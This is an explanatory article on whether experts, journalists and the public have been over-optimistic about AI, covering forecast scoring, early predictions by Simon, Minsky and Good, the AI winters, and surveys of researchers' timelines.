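# Over-optimism about AI among experts, journalists and the public

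## What does it mean to be over-optimistic about AI?

Over-optimism about artificial intelligence (AI) means expecting computers to gain some ability, or some role in everyday life, sooner than they do. Examples go back to the 1950s, when the field began. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) argued that "over-optimism among the public, the media, and even experts" can arise from a few shared fallacies in how people talk about AI and think about intelligence.

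Mitchell wanted to explain why AI goes through cycles of optimism and disappointment. In an "AI spring", a new technique does something impressive, researchers predict rapid progress and commercial success, and governments and companies invest heavily. In the "AI winter" that follows, progress stalls, and funding and interest decline for some years. By her account, the field had been through this cycle several times, and in 2021 she thought it likely to continue. She blamed four fallacies: that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines, that it is appropriate to describe programs in words borrowed from human thought ("wishful mnemonics"), and that intelligence is all in the brain.

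Her thesis is that these groups expect AI too soon, partly because they have mistaken ideas about intelligence. To show that they expect it too soon, she mostly quoted headlines, company announcements and remarks by famous researchers that turned out wrong. These quotations show that some people made the mistake, but not how many, since someone collecting failed predictions can leave out the colleagues who stayed cautious. She also counted as recent optimism some surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018, in which the median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level AI (roughly, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do it) by some date between 2040 and 2060. Nobody can yet say whether those dates were too early.

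Most of the AI capability forecasts from the 2020s that anyone has scored predicted slower progress than occurred. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Almost everyone, including AI researchers, had expected too little. The main exception was company leaders, whose forecasts were only slightly too early. It is therefore unclear how far experts, journalists and the public share the error Mitchell described, and the answer may well differ by decade, group and type of forecast. Mitchell has kept her wider view that AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do, which she explained again in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). That view is about how the systems work, so it could be right even if they improve faster than anyone forecast.

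### Soon, widespread or good

A person who sounds optimistic about AI may expect a capability soon, meaning that a system will be able to do something in a test or demonstration. They may instead expect early deployment, meaning that such a system will soon be used at scale in ordinary work and life. Or they may have a favourable attitude to AI, believing that it will do more good than harm, whenever it comes.

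In an invented example, three people hold different views about AI interpreters in court. An engineer expects an AI system to match certified interpreters in tests within two years, but she expects judges to keep it out of courtrooms for another twenty and thinks defendants would be worse off with it. A court clerk believes machines will stay clearly worse than people for decades, but he expects his court to install them next year anyway to save money, which he dreads. A defence lawyer thinks a good machine interpreter would greatly help clients who speak rare languages, but she doesn't expect one to be built or adopted before she retires. If a good system arrives in ten years, the engineer was over-optimistic about capability. If the clerk's court doesn't install machines next year, he was over-optimistic about deployment. The lawyer's belief that a good interpreter would help her clients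 can't be too early, because it doesn't predict when one will arrive.

Real people divide in the same way. At a conference in Berkeley, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI heard a talk by Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) will kill everyone. Many others there expected human-level AI soon. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan holds nearly the opposite views. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and complained that alarm about it harms technological development. He doubts that AI will advance so quickly, but he has spent his career on the technology and wants it to go well.

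The gap between what AI can do and how widely it is used matters for judging forecasts, because people predicting one often think they disagree with people predicting the other. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Productivity in American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories took up electricity. But software can spread much faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the delay with electricity is a poor guide to how long the delay with AI will be.

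Some forecasters expect large advances in AI but only modestly faster economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with proven records and the general public. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030. The average economist gave a 61% chance to "moderate" or "rapid" progress, and even in the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. Yet the median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year, against about 2.0% in the usual medium-run projections. Scoring these respondents on growth alone would therefore reveal little about whether they had judged AI capabilities correctly.

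Even forecasts about capability alone vary with the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A critic who says that researchers were too optimistic about "human-level AI" has to specify which of these forecasts they mean.

### How to score a forecast

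The simplest check is to compare the predicted date with the date the event happened. Someone who predicted 2020 for an event that happened in 2024 was four years too early. This works only if there are clear rules for deciding whether the event happened. Otherwise, two forecasters with opposite views can each claim to have been right. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ask 339 experts about AI in monthly surveys. To prevent such disputes, they set the rules for deciding each question before anyone answers it.

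Careful forecasters usually give probabilities as well as dates. A common way to mark them is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability *p* that a forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible; a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The choice of *p* affects only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Murphy and colleagues tie their panel's pay to scoring rules of this type. Many earlier surveys paid the same whatever the answer, so respondents were free to express a mood.

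The word "median" has two meanings in this literature. A person's median forecast is the value they think the actual outcome is equally likely to be above or below. A group's median is the middle answer when its members' answers are put in order. When Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert's median forecast was 18%, and the median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

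A group's median can hide wide disagreement. The same panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution stands, an expert who said 81% will receive a Brier penalty of about 0.04, and one who said 30% will receive 0.49.

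A forecast's median can also differ from its mode, the single most likely date. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, gave a modal forecast, and Todd points out that its creators' mode was earlier than their median. This is to be expected when an event might come soon but could also take decades. A reader who judges the mode as if it were a median will think the forecasters expected faster progress than they did.

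Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched the observed rates, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

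These measures can give different results, as an invented example shows. In January 2010, three forecasters estimate when a computer will first beat the world champion at a certain board game. A computer does so in mid-2020.

| | Priya | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | end of 2017 | mid-2026 | mid-2020 |
| Range with an 80% chance | 2014–2022 | 2019–2040 | 2019–2021 |
| Chance of a win by the end of 2017 | 50% | 5% | 2% |
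| Brier penalty | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Chance of a win by the end of 2020 | 80% | 15% | 70% |
| Brier penalty | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Outcomes inside the 80% range, on 20 other questions | 16 | 15 | 7 |

Priya's forecast was two and a half years too early and Tom's was six years too late. Lena got the date right, but she is far too confident in her forecasts. Her 80% ranges should have contained about 16 of the 20 other outcomes but contained only seven, so her success with the board game was probably partly luck. The median of the three forecasts was mid-2020, which was exactly right even though two of them missed by years.

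Priya has the best score of the three on the 2020 question, even though she expected the win too soon, because the win did come by then. Over-optimism raises a forecaster's penalty only when the event hasn't happened by the deadline, so the choice of deadlines has some influence on who looks rash.

A similar problem distorts long-range forecasts of AI. Suppose a hundred forecasts all have median dates in the 2040s. In 2026 we can score only those whose events have already happened, and all of those predicted too late a date. We can't yet score any that predicted too early a date. Questions with a fixed date in the near future avoid most of this problem, but AI forecasts still tend to fail together. One very good year for language models can overturn predictions about mathematics, programming and company revenue at the same time, so ten misses in the same direction may be closer to one surprise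 than to ten.

### Who counts as an expert

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was puzzled that highly credentialed analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would come next. Their disagreement made it hard to say what "expert" meant. Expertise is even harder to define for AI, because a forecast may require understanding what the next systems can do, understanding how quickly employers and regulators will respond, and skill at forecasting, and few people are strong in all three.

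AI researchers know the technical obstacles at first hand. Murphy and colleagues recruited researchers from among the most-cited authors and those with top-rated papers at leading conferences. However, expertise in AI does not guarantee accurate forecasts about it, and these researchers chose to make the field their career. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are hopeful about AI, and that none of them can have a track record on forecasting human-level AI, because no such forecast has yet been checked against the outcome.

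The leaders of AI companies see systems that outsiders don't, and they know how much computing power they are about to buy. They also have the most to gain if investors, recruits and others believe them. That is a reason to check their forecasts carefully, but not to assume they are wrong.

Economists study how technologies spread and how they affect wages and output. Karger and colleagues drew their economists from people who write about AI and the economy, speakers at conferences on the subject, and the faculties of the top 100 economics departments. Economists' incomes depend less than founders' on AI arriving on time. But many economists know AI systems mainly as outside observers.

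Superforecasters are chosen only for their forecasting record. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, and others did very well on a public forecasting website. The questions were largely geopolitical. Superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI, but they spent more time on the surveys by Murphy and colleagues than the other groups did. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each round, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public.

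Neither expertise in AI nor skill at forecasting guarantees accurate predictions about AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that makes predictions, concludes from earlier research that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, and that skill at forecasting in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025, and both clearly beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress.

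Mitchell named journalists alongside the public and the experts, but neither that tournament nor the surveys by Karger and Murphy have a separate group for them. Any claim that the media expect AI too soon therefore has to rest on what they print and broadcast, and it is often hard to tell whether an expectation in a report is the reporter's own or that of the person quoted.

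## How far did early researchers and reporters overestimate AI?

The field of artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. The workshop's four organisers included the mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky and the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon. In their 1955 proposal, they planned to make machines use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They thought ten well-chosen scientists could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in two months.

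Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, find this confidence badly mistaken but understandable. The organisers had long experience of reducing complicated problems to working models. Computers could already do calculations that had once needed highly skilled people, and nobody had reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be much harder. Even in 1955, though, a critic could have pointed out how little memory computers had. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits, so anyone who expected to fit intelligence into such a computer was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

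### Dates from the pioneers

Some of the founders soon gave dates for their predictions. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also predicted that by then critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by computers, and psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs. Simon had presented the paper to operations researchers in November 1957.

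People usually remember Simon's talk for its claim that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He also cautioned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", according to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). He mentioned one that found proofs of theorems, one that learned to tell two letters apart and one that designed small electric motors.

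The chess forecast is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Judging the other forecasts depends on which theorems count as important and which critics one asks. Simon also said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", without giving a year. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts and read them in context for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks this phrase sounds like the next few decades.

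In 1960 Simon made his best-known forecast, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to describe the jobs people would keep. He expected people to have a comparative advantage in flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands, and moving over rough ground. Langlois judged in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) that the 1960 article's predictions about the division of labour had held up remarkably well.

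Comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better at a task. A manager who types faster than her secretary may still do better to leave the typing to him and spend her time managing. In the same way, people could keep their jobs even if machines were better at everything. Simon wrote in the same passage that machines would be technologically able to do any work and that, for economic reasons, people would still do some of it. In context, his forecast about deployment looks better, but his forecast about capability was still far too early.

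I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave dates in his predictions about AI several times, so readers can follow how his expectations changed. Muehlhauser collected these predictions.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | about 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | a machine able to set off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
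| 1965 | an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at all intellectual work | more likely than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | about 1994, give or take ten years |

The 1959 range comes from Good's own formula, "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". It was conditional on someone building the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he argued that the main problem was to reach the intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but one with the intelligence of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. He guessed the price at about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way. Between 1962 and 1970 his predicted date moved sixteen years later, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1962. Even the latest year in his last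 range, 2004, was too early.

Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." This had not happened when he died in 2016. He was more confident in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" within a generation. Mitchell quotes only the more famous but less bold remainder of that sentence, where Minsky says that the problem of creating artificial intelligence will be "substantially solved".

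### What reporters added

In July 1958 the New York Times reported on the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The US Navy, which funded the work, expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* reprints another headline about the machine, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

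The perceptron's actual task was to tell squares from circles. Light sensors sent signals through random connections to two groups of units, one for each shape, and the group with the stronger total signal determined the answer. The units that produced that answer then gained strength. During training the experimenter forced the right answer each time, so a new square would tend to excite units that earlier squares had strengthened. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that after 100 examples of each shape, a machine with 100 units in each group would be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% on new ones. He wrote that computer simulations had confirmed the main predictions of his theory.

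The Times was passing on what Rosenblatt and his sponsor believed when it went from a machine that could tell squares apart to one that would be conscious. Rosenblatt's own article opened by announcing that "we are now about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognize its surroundings without human training or control. Later in the article, he admitted that the perceptrons he had developed so far eventually gave the same answer to everything if left without an experimenter. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he also claimed that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence.

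A second expert might have raised some doubt. In a December 1958 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that Rosenblatt had admitted at a recent symposium that both his new mathematical work and the earlier work it replaced were incorrect. The remaining evidence was experimental, and as far as Good knew, nobody had yet reported the experiments properly. Despite these doubts about the perceptron, Good was optimistic about the field and expected an artificial brain in about twenty years.

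Twelve years later, a reporter went well beyond his sources in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In his account, a scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform, and the robot went down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into each open door until it found the right room. It then fetched a ramp, straightened it against the platform, drove up and pushed the block off. Darrach wrote that the robot, suitably equipped, could travel about the moon for months, collecting rocks and bridging crevices without instructions from Earth.

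Darrach then quoted Minsky as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. It would start to educate itself and within months reach genius level. Darrach wrote that when he checked this with others in the field, many thought Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but all agreed that such a machine would come.

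Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found the denial in several histories of AI. One reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and another that he issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview that appeared in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the robot project, said that Darrach never saw a demonstration, because the team was changing computer systems throughout his visit, and that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that the real robot could barely manage straight corridors. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, throughout the article and called the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald".

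Nobody can now establish what Minsky told Darrach. Minsky later claimed that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that view is from 1981, and people tend to remember their old forecasts as better than they were. Minsky's confident 1967 forecast also counts against his claim, though "within a generation" is much longer than three to eight years. Darrach's article contains so many other errors that it is weak evidence for the shorter figure, and Minsky's own book is better evidence of his optimism.

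The article also contained good reasons to doubt its timetable. Darrach reported that the robot understood about 100 words of written English and that computers had trouble telling spoken words from noise. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain to a machine that "Mary had a little lamb" doesn't mean she ate it for lunch.

### Researchers who expected slower progress

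Some of the people closest to the early work were much less sure how fast it would progress. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider accepted that machines would probably outdo the brain in most of its functions one day, but he expected a long period first in which people and computers did the main intellectual work together. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added. That range is almost impossible to refute, but it fairly reflected how little anyone knew.

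The optimists also failed to persuade some well-informed outsiders. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computers was almost completely false because it took no account of progress. Minsky then suggested that with a larger memory the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.) Minsky was more willing to bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than people. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" and wondered whether he would live that long.

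Shannon, who spoke on the same panel, is harder to classify. He argued that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer that would be very difficult to invent. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser therefore counts him among the sceptics. But Mitchell lists him with the optimists, because he said in 1961 that he confidently expected a laboratory to produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. He may have thought a machine could look like a film robot without having general intelligence, or his mood may have varied, but in either case a single quotation is weak evidence of what he expected.

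The most substantial criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND research institute. Some histories of the field present Dreyfus as badly misinformed, while others say he was right on many counts but unhelpfully rude. Muehlhauser expected to agree with the first group but changed his mind on reading the report, which he found largely correct about the methods of the 1960s and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one running the kind of programs people then wrote, and this narrower claim has held up much better than the wider one. AI researchers hardly answered him at the time, and when they did, they often misdescribed his argument.

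The earliest known survey of researchers' expectations, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it to take 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50. The median estimate was therefore between 1992 and 2022.

Those fifty years have passed without AI reaching the "adult human" level the 1972 survey asked about, so nearly six in ten respondents expected it too soon. These experts were clearly over-optimistic, but much less so than those described in Life two years earlier, when fifteen years was supposedly a common estimate. The survey was taken after the early confidence had begun to fade. No comparable figures exist for 1960, when opinion may have been more hopeful, and the next expert survey on the question that Muehlhauser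 knows of was in 2005.

### The end of the first wave

Enthusiasm collapsed first in machine translation. In 1966 an advisory committee to the American government reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Three years before the report, Shannon had written that really good translation would require computers to have at least some primitive notion of what a text meant.

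In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that simple neural networks could solve only very limited kinds of problem. To see how such a limit can arise, suppose a single unit has to fire when exactly one of two lights is on. It adds a weight *a* if the first light is on and *b* if the second is on, and it fires if the total is greater than a threshold *t*.

- With both lights off the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so *t* can't be less than 0.
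- With one light on it must fire, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*.
- With both on, the total is *a* + *b*, which is more than 2*t* and so more than *t*. The unit fires when it shouldn't.

No choice of weights solves the problem, so longer training does not help. A network with another layer of units can solve it, but funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing. Minsky had helped to lower hopes for neural networks, although his forecasts for AI in general were among the boldest.

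In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government and was very negative about its prospects. The government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States a study group for the Defense Department was also pessimistic, and the department's research agency cut its spending on AI around the same time. Pessimism about AI was not the only reason for the cut, because a new law had required the agency to fund work with a military purpose instead of basic research.

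These reports were persuasive partly because the techniques had worked only on carefully simplified problems. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered finding the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. By the time he joined it a few years later, researchers had found that their methods didn't seem to work on larger and more complicated problems. Historians disagree about whether the whole field went through a winter in those years. Nils Nilsson, another head of the Shakey project, dated AI's "boomtimes" from about 1975, because the promise of practical applications kept total funding up while basic research struggled.

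### Expert systems and the second wave

Among AI applications, expert systems attracted the most money. Programmers built them by interviewing specialists and writing down the specialists' knowledge as a large set of rules, such as "if the customer orders this processor, add that power supply". The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for its computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 more in development. During the 1980s the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

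Governments also backed AI. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium and the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large military research programme, while Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

Expert systems turned out to be brittle: they failed when a situation differed from those their rules covered. For example, a program that diagnoses house plants might have a rule that yellow leaves and damp soil mean too much water. If someone described a plastic fern that had yellowed in the sun and stood in damp soil, the program would recommend watering it less, because no gardener had thought to mention that the plant must be alive. Mitchell traces this brittleness to specialists relying on common sense without being aware of it, and so leaving it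 out of the rules. Adding the missing knowledge was slow. In *AI: Great Expectations*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, Brooks (1988) wrote that broadening the systems had been "frustratingly difficult" and that the boom in them had recently gone bust. He noted that neural networks had already become the next fashion, for the second time.

In 1984 the AI scientist Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by describing a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He imagined that within five years autonomous vehicles might fail to work, funding collapse, every start-up go under, and researchers rush to rename their projects to hide any connection with AI. He called this an "AI winter" and urged his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.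 The winter came at roughly the time he had imagined. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in job applications.

Some journalists were also cautious. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with the question of whether AI was on the verge of a breakthrough, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Two years later the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering and predicted that systems that could routinely beat human experts would be much rarer than "the hoopla" suggested.

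### How much of the usual story holds up

Muehlhauser's reading of the history supports the common claim that early researchers wrongly promised human-level machines within a couple of decades much more strongly than the claim that they repeated the mistake in the 1980s. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered how the earlier forecasts had turned out. Of the 65 individual forecasts in a collection he examined, only three came from the years 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on estimates of when computers would match the processing power of the brain and had little to do with expert systems.

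Investors in the 1980s mostly bet that narrow programs would soon be useful and profitable across industry. They were too optimistic about deployment and somewhat too optimistic about what the programs could do outside their specialities, which cost a great deal of money. Their mistakes were not a second failed forecast of human-level AI, although the Fifth Generation project's ambitions came closer to one.

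Some old forecasts have become more extreme in the retelling. Brooks's 1988 column said that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would talk to neural networks in English. In 2025 Brooks went back to the paper he thought he had been describing, by the engineer Bernard Widrow. Widrow had written that people would teach a new type of computer "with the language of men, not with machine language", and had planned a larger version of his machine for the following year, but he hadn't promised conversation in English by 1963. Brooks admitted overstating Widrow's claim, though he still thinks the original was wildly overblown for a machine with about 1,500 adjustable weights.

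There are also very few early forecasts to judge by. Only five of the 65 in Muehlhauser's collection come from AI scientists before 1971, and the great majority of early papers don't mention how soon human-level AI might arrive. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. If so, the recorded forecasts make the field look more confident than it was.

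A careful contemporary might have avoided the optimists' mistake. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he could well have believed them. He thinks that with more than 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. But he made these guesses knowing how the next fifty years had gone.

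## Do experts, company leaders and the public expect the same pace?

The most cited evidence that experts and laypeople make the same mistake about AI comes from a collection of old forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) draws on 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

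Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. Experts also disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing. One cynical explanation for why "about twenty years" is so popular is that it makes a researcher's work sound as if it will soon matter, but nobody can show the date was wrong until the researcher is close to retirement.

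Before looking at the data, they had also expected experts to do badly at this. Earlier research on expertise suggests that people judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next morning, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades for an answer and has no earlier case to learn from.

Armstrong and Sotala also pointed out that 15 of the forecasts had already failed, and that these showed much the same pattern as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forecast can fail only once its date has passed. Any list of failures therefore leaves out most long-range forecasts, however bad they are.

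### A misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that Armstrong and Sotala had not compared experts with non-experts. They had apparently mistaken a column headed "expert authority" in the published spreadsheet for a list of experts. It was one of eight columns, including "causal model" and "outside view", that recorded how the forecaster had arrived at the date. No column recorded whether the forecaster was an expert. Exactly 62 forecasts had the "expert authority" label, the same as the number of experts in their paper. Both men agreed that they had made an error.

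"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without explaining it, or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. Brad Darrach, the Life reporter who quoted Minsky, therefore counted as an expert, while the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel did not. Five people, including I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala had actually found that forecasts based on unexplained expert opinion resembled the others. That isn't very surprising, since the same person may give reasons on one occasion and not on the next.

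Armstrong then used an edited version of the same data to count the forecasts again by the forecaster's field. One group was people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.

| Forecaster | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
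| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts (58 in all), which would make the 13% in the "others" row a single forecast. With so few forecasts, the difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers (7 of 13 against 6 of 22) could easily be due to chance. The table does not support the idea that laypeople were as hopeful as experts. The most hopeful forecasters were those who had chosen to work on general intelligence, and people who thought it was a century away would have been less likely to choose that work.

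### Does everyone expect AI just before they die?

According to the "Maes-Garreau law", people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed the law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau. Examples that seem to fit are easy to find, such as Minsky's remark in 1961 that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime".

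Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. When dates are spread over many decades, some will land in that window by luck. The misread column doesn't affect this result, because the test didn't compare experts with anyone else. The law may describe a few people, but not forecasters in general.

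### What AI researchers expect

Surveys have an advantage over collections of published forecasts because they include researchers who would never publish one. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

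AI Impacts has since run a longer series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with one from 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they thought an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are when the average curve reaches 50%.

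| Year of survey | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected human-level AI, meaning AI that can do every task, hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, it moved thirteen years earlier. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If researchers always put human-level AI a fixed number of years away, the expected date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022.

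The dates in the two columns should be much closer together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yet in each survey the dates were more than sixty years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest case may have made them more cautious.

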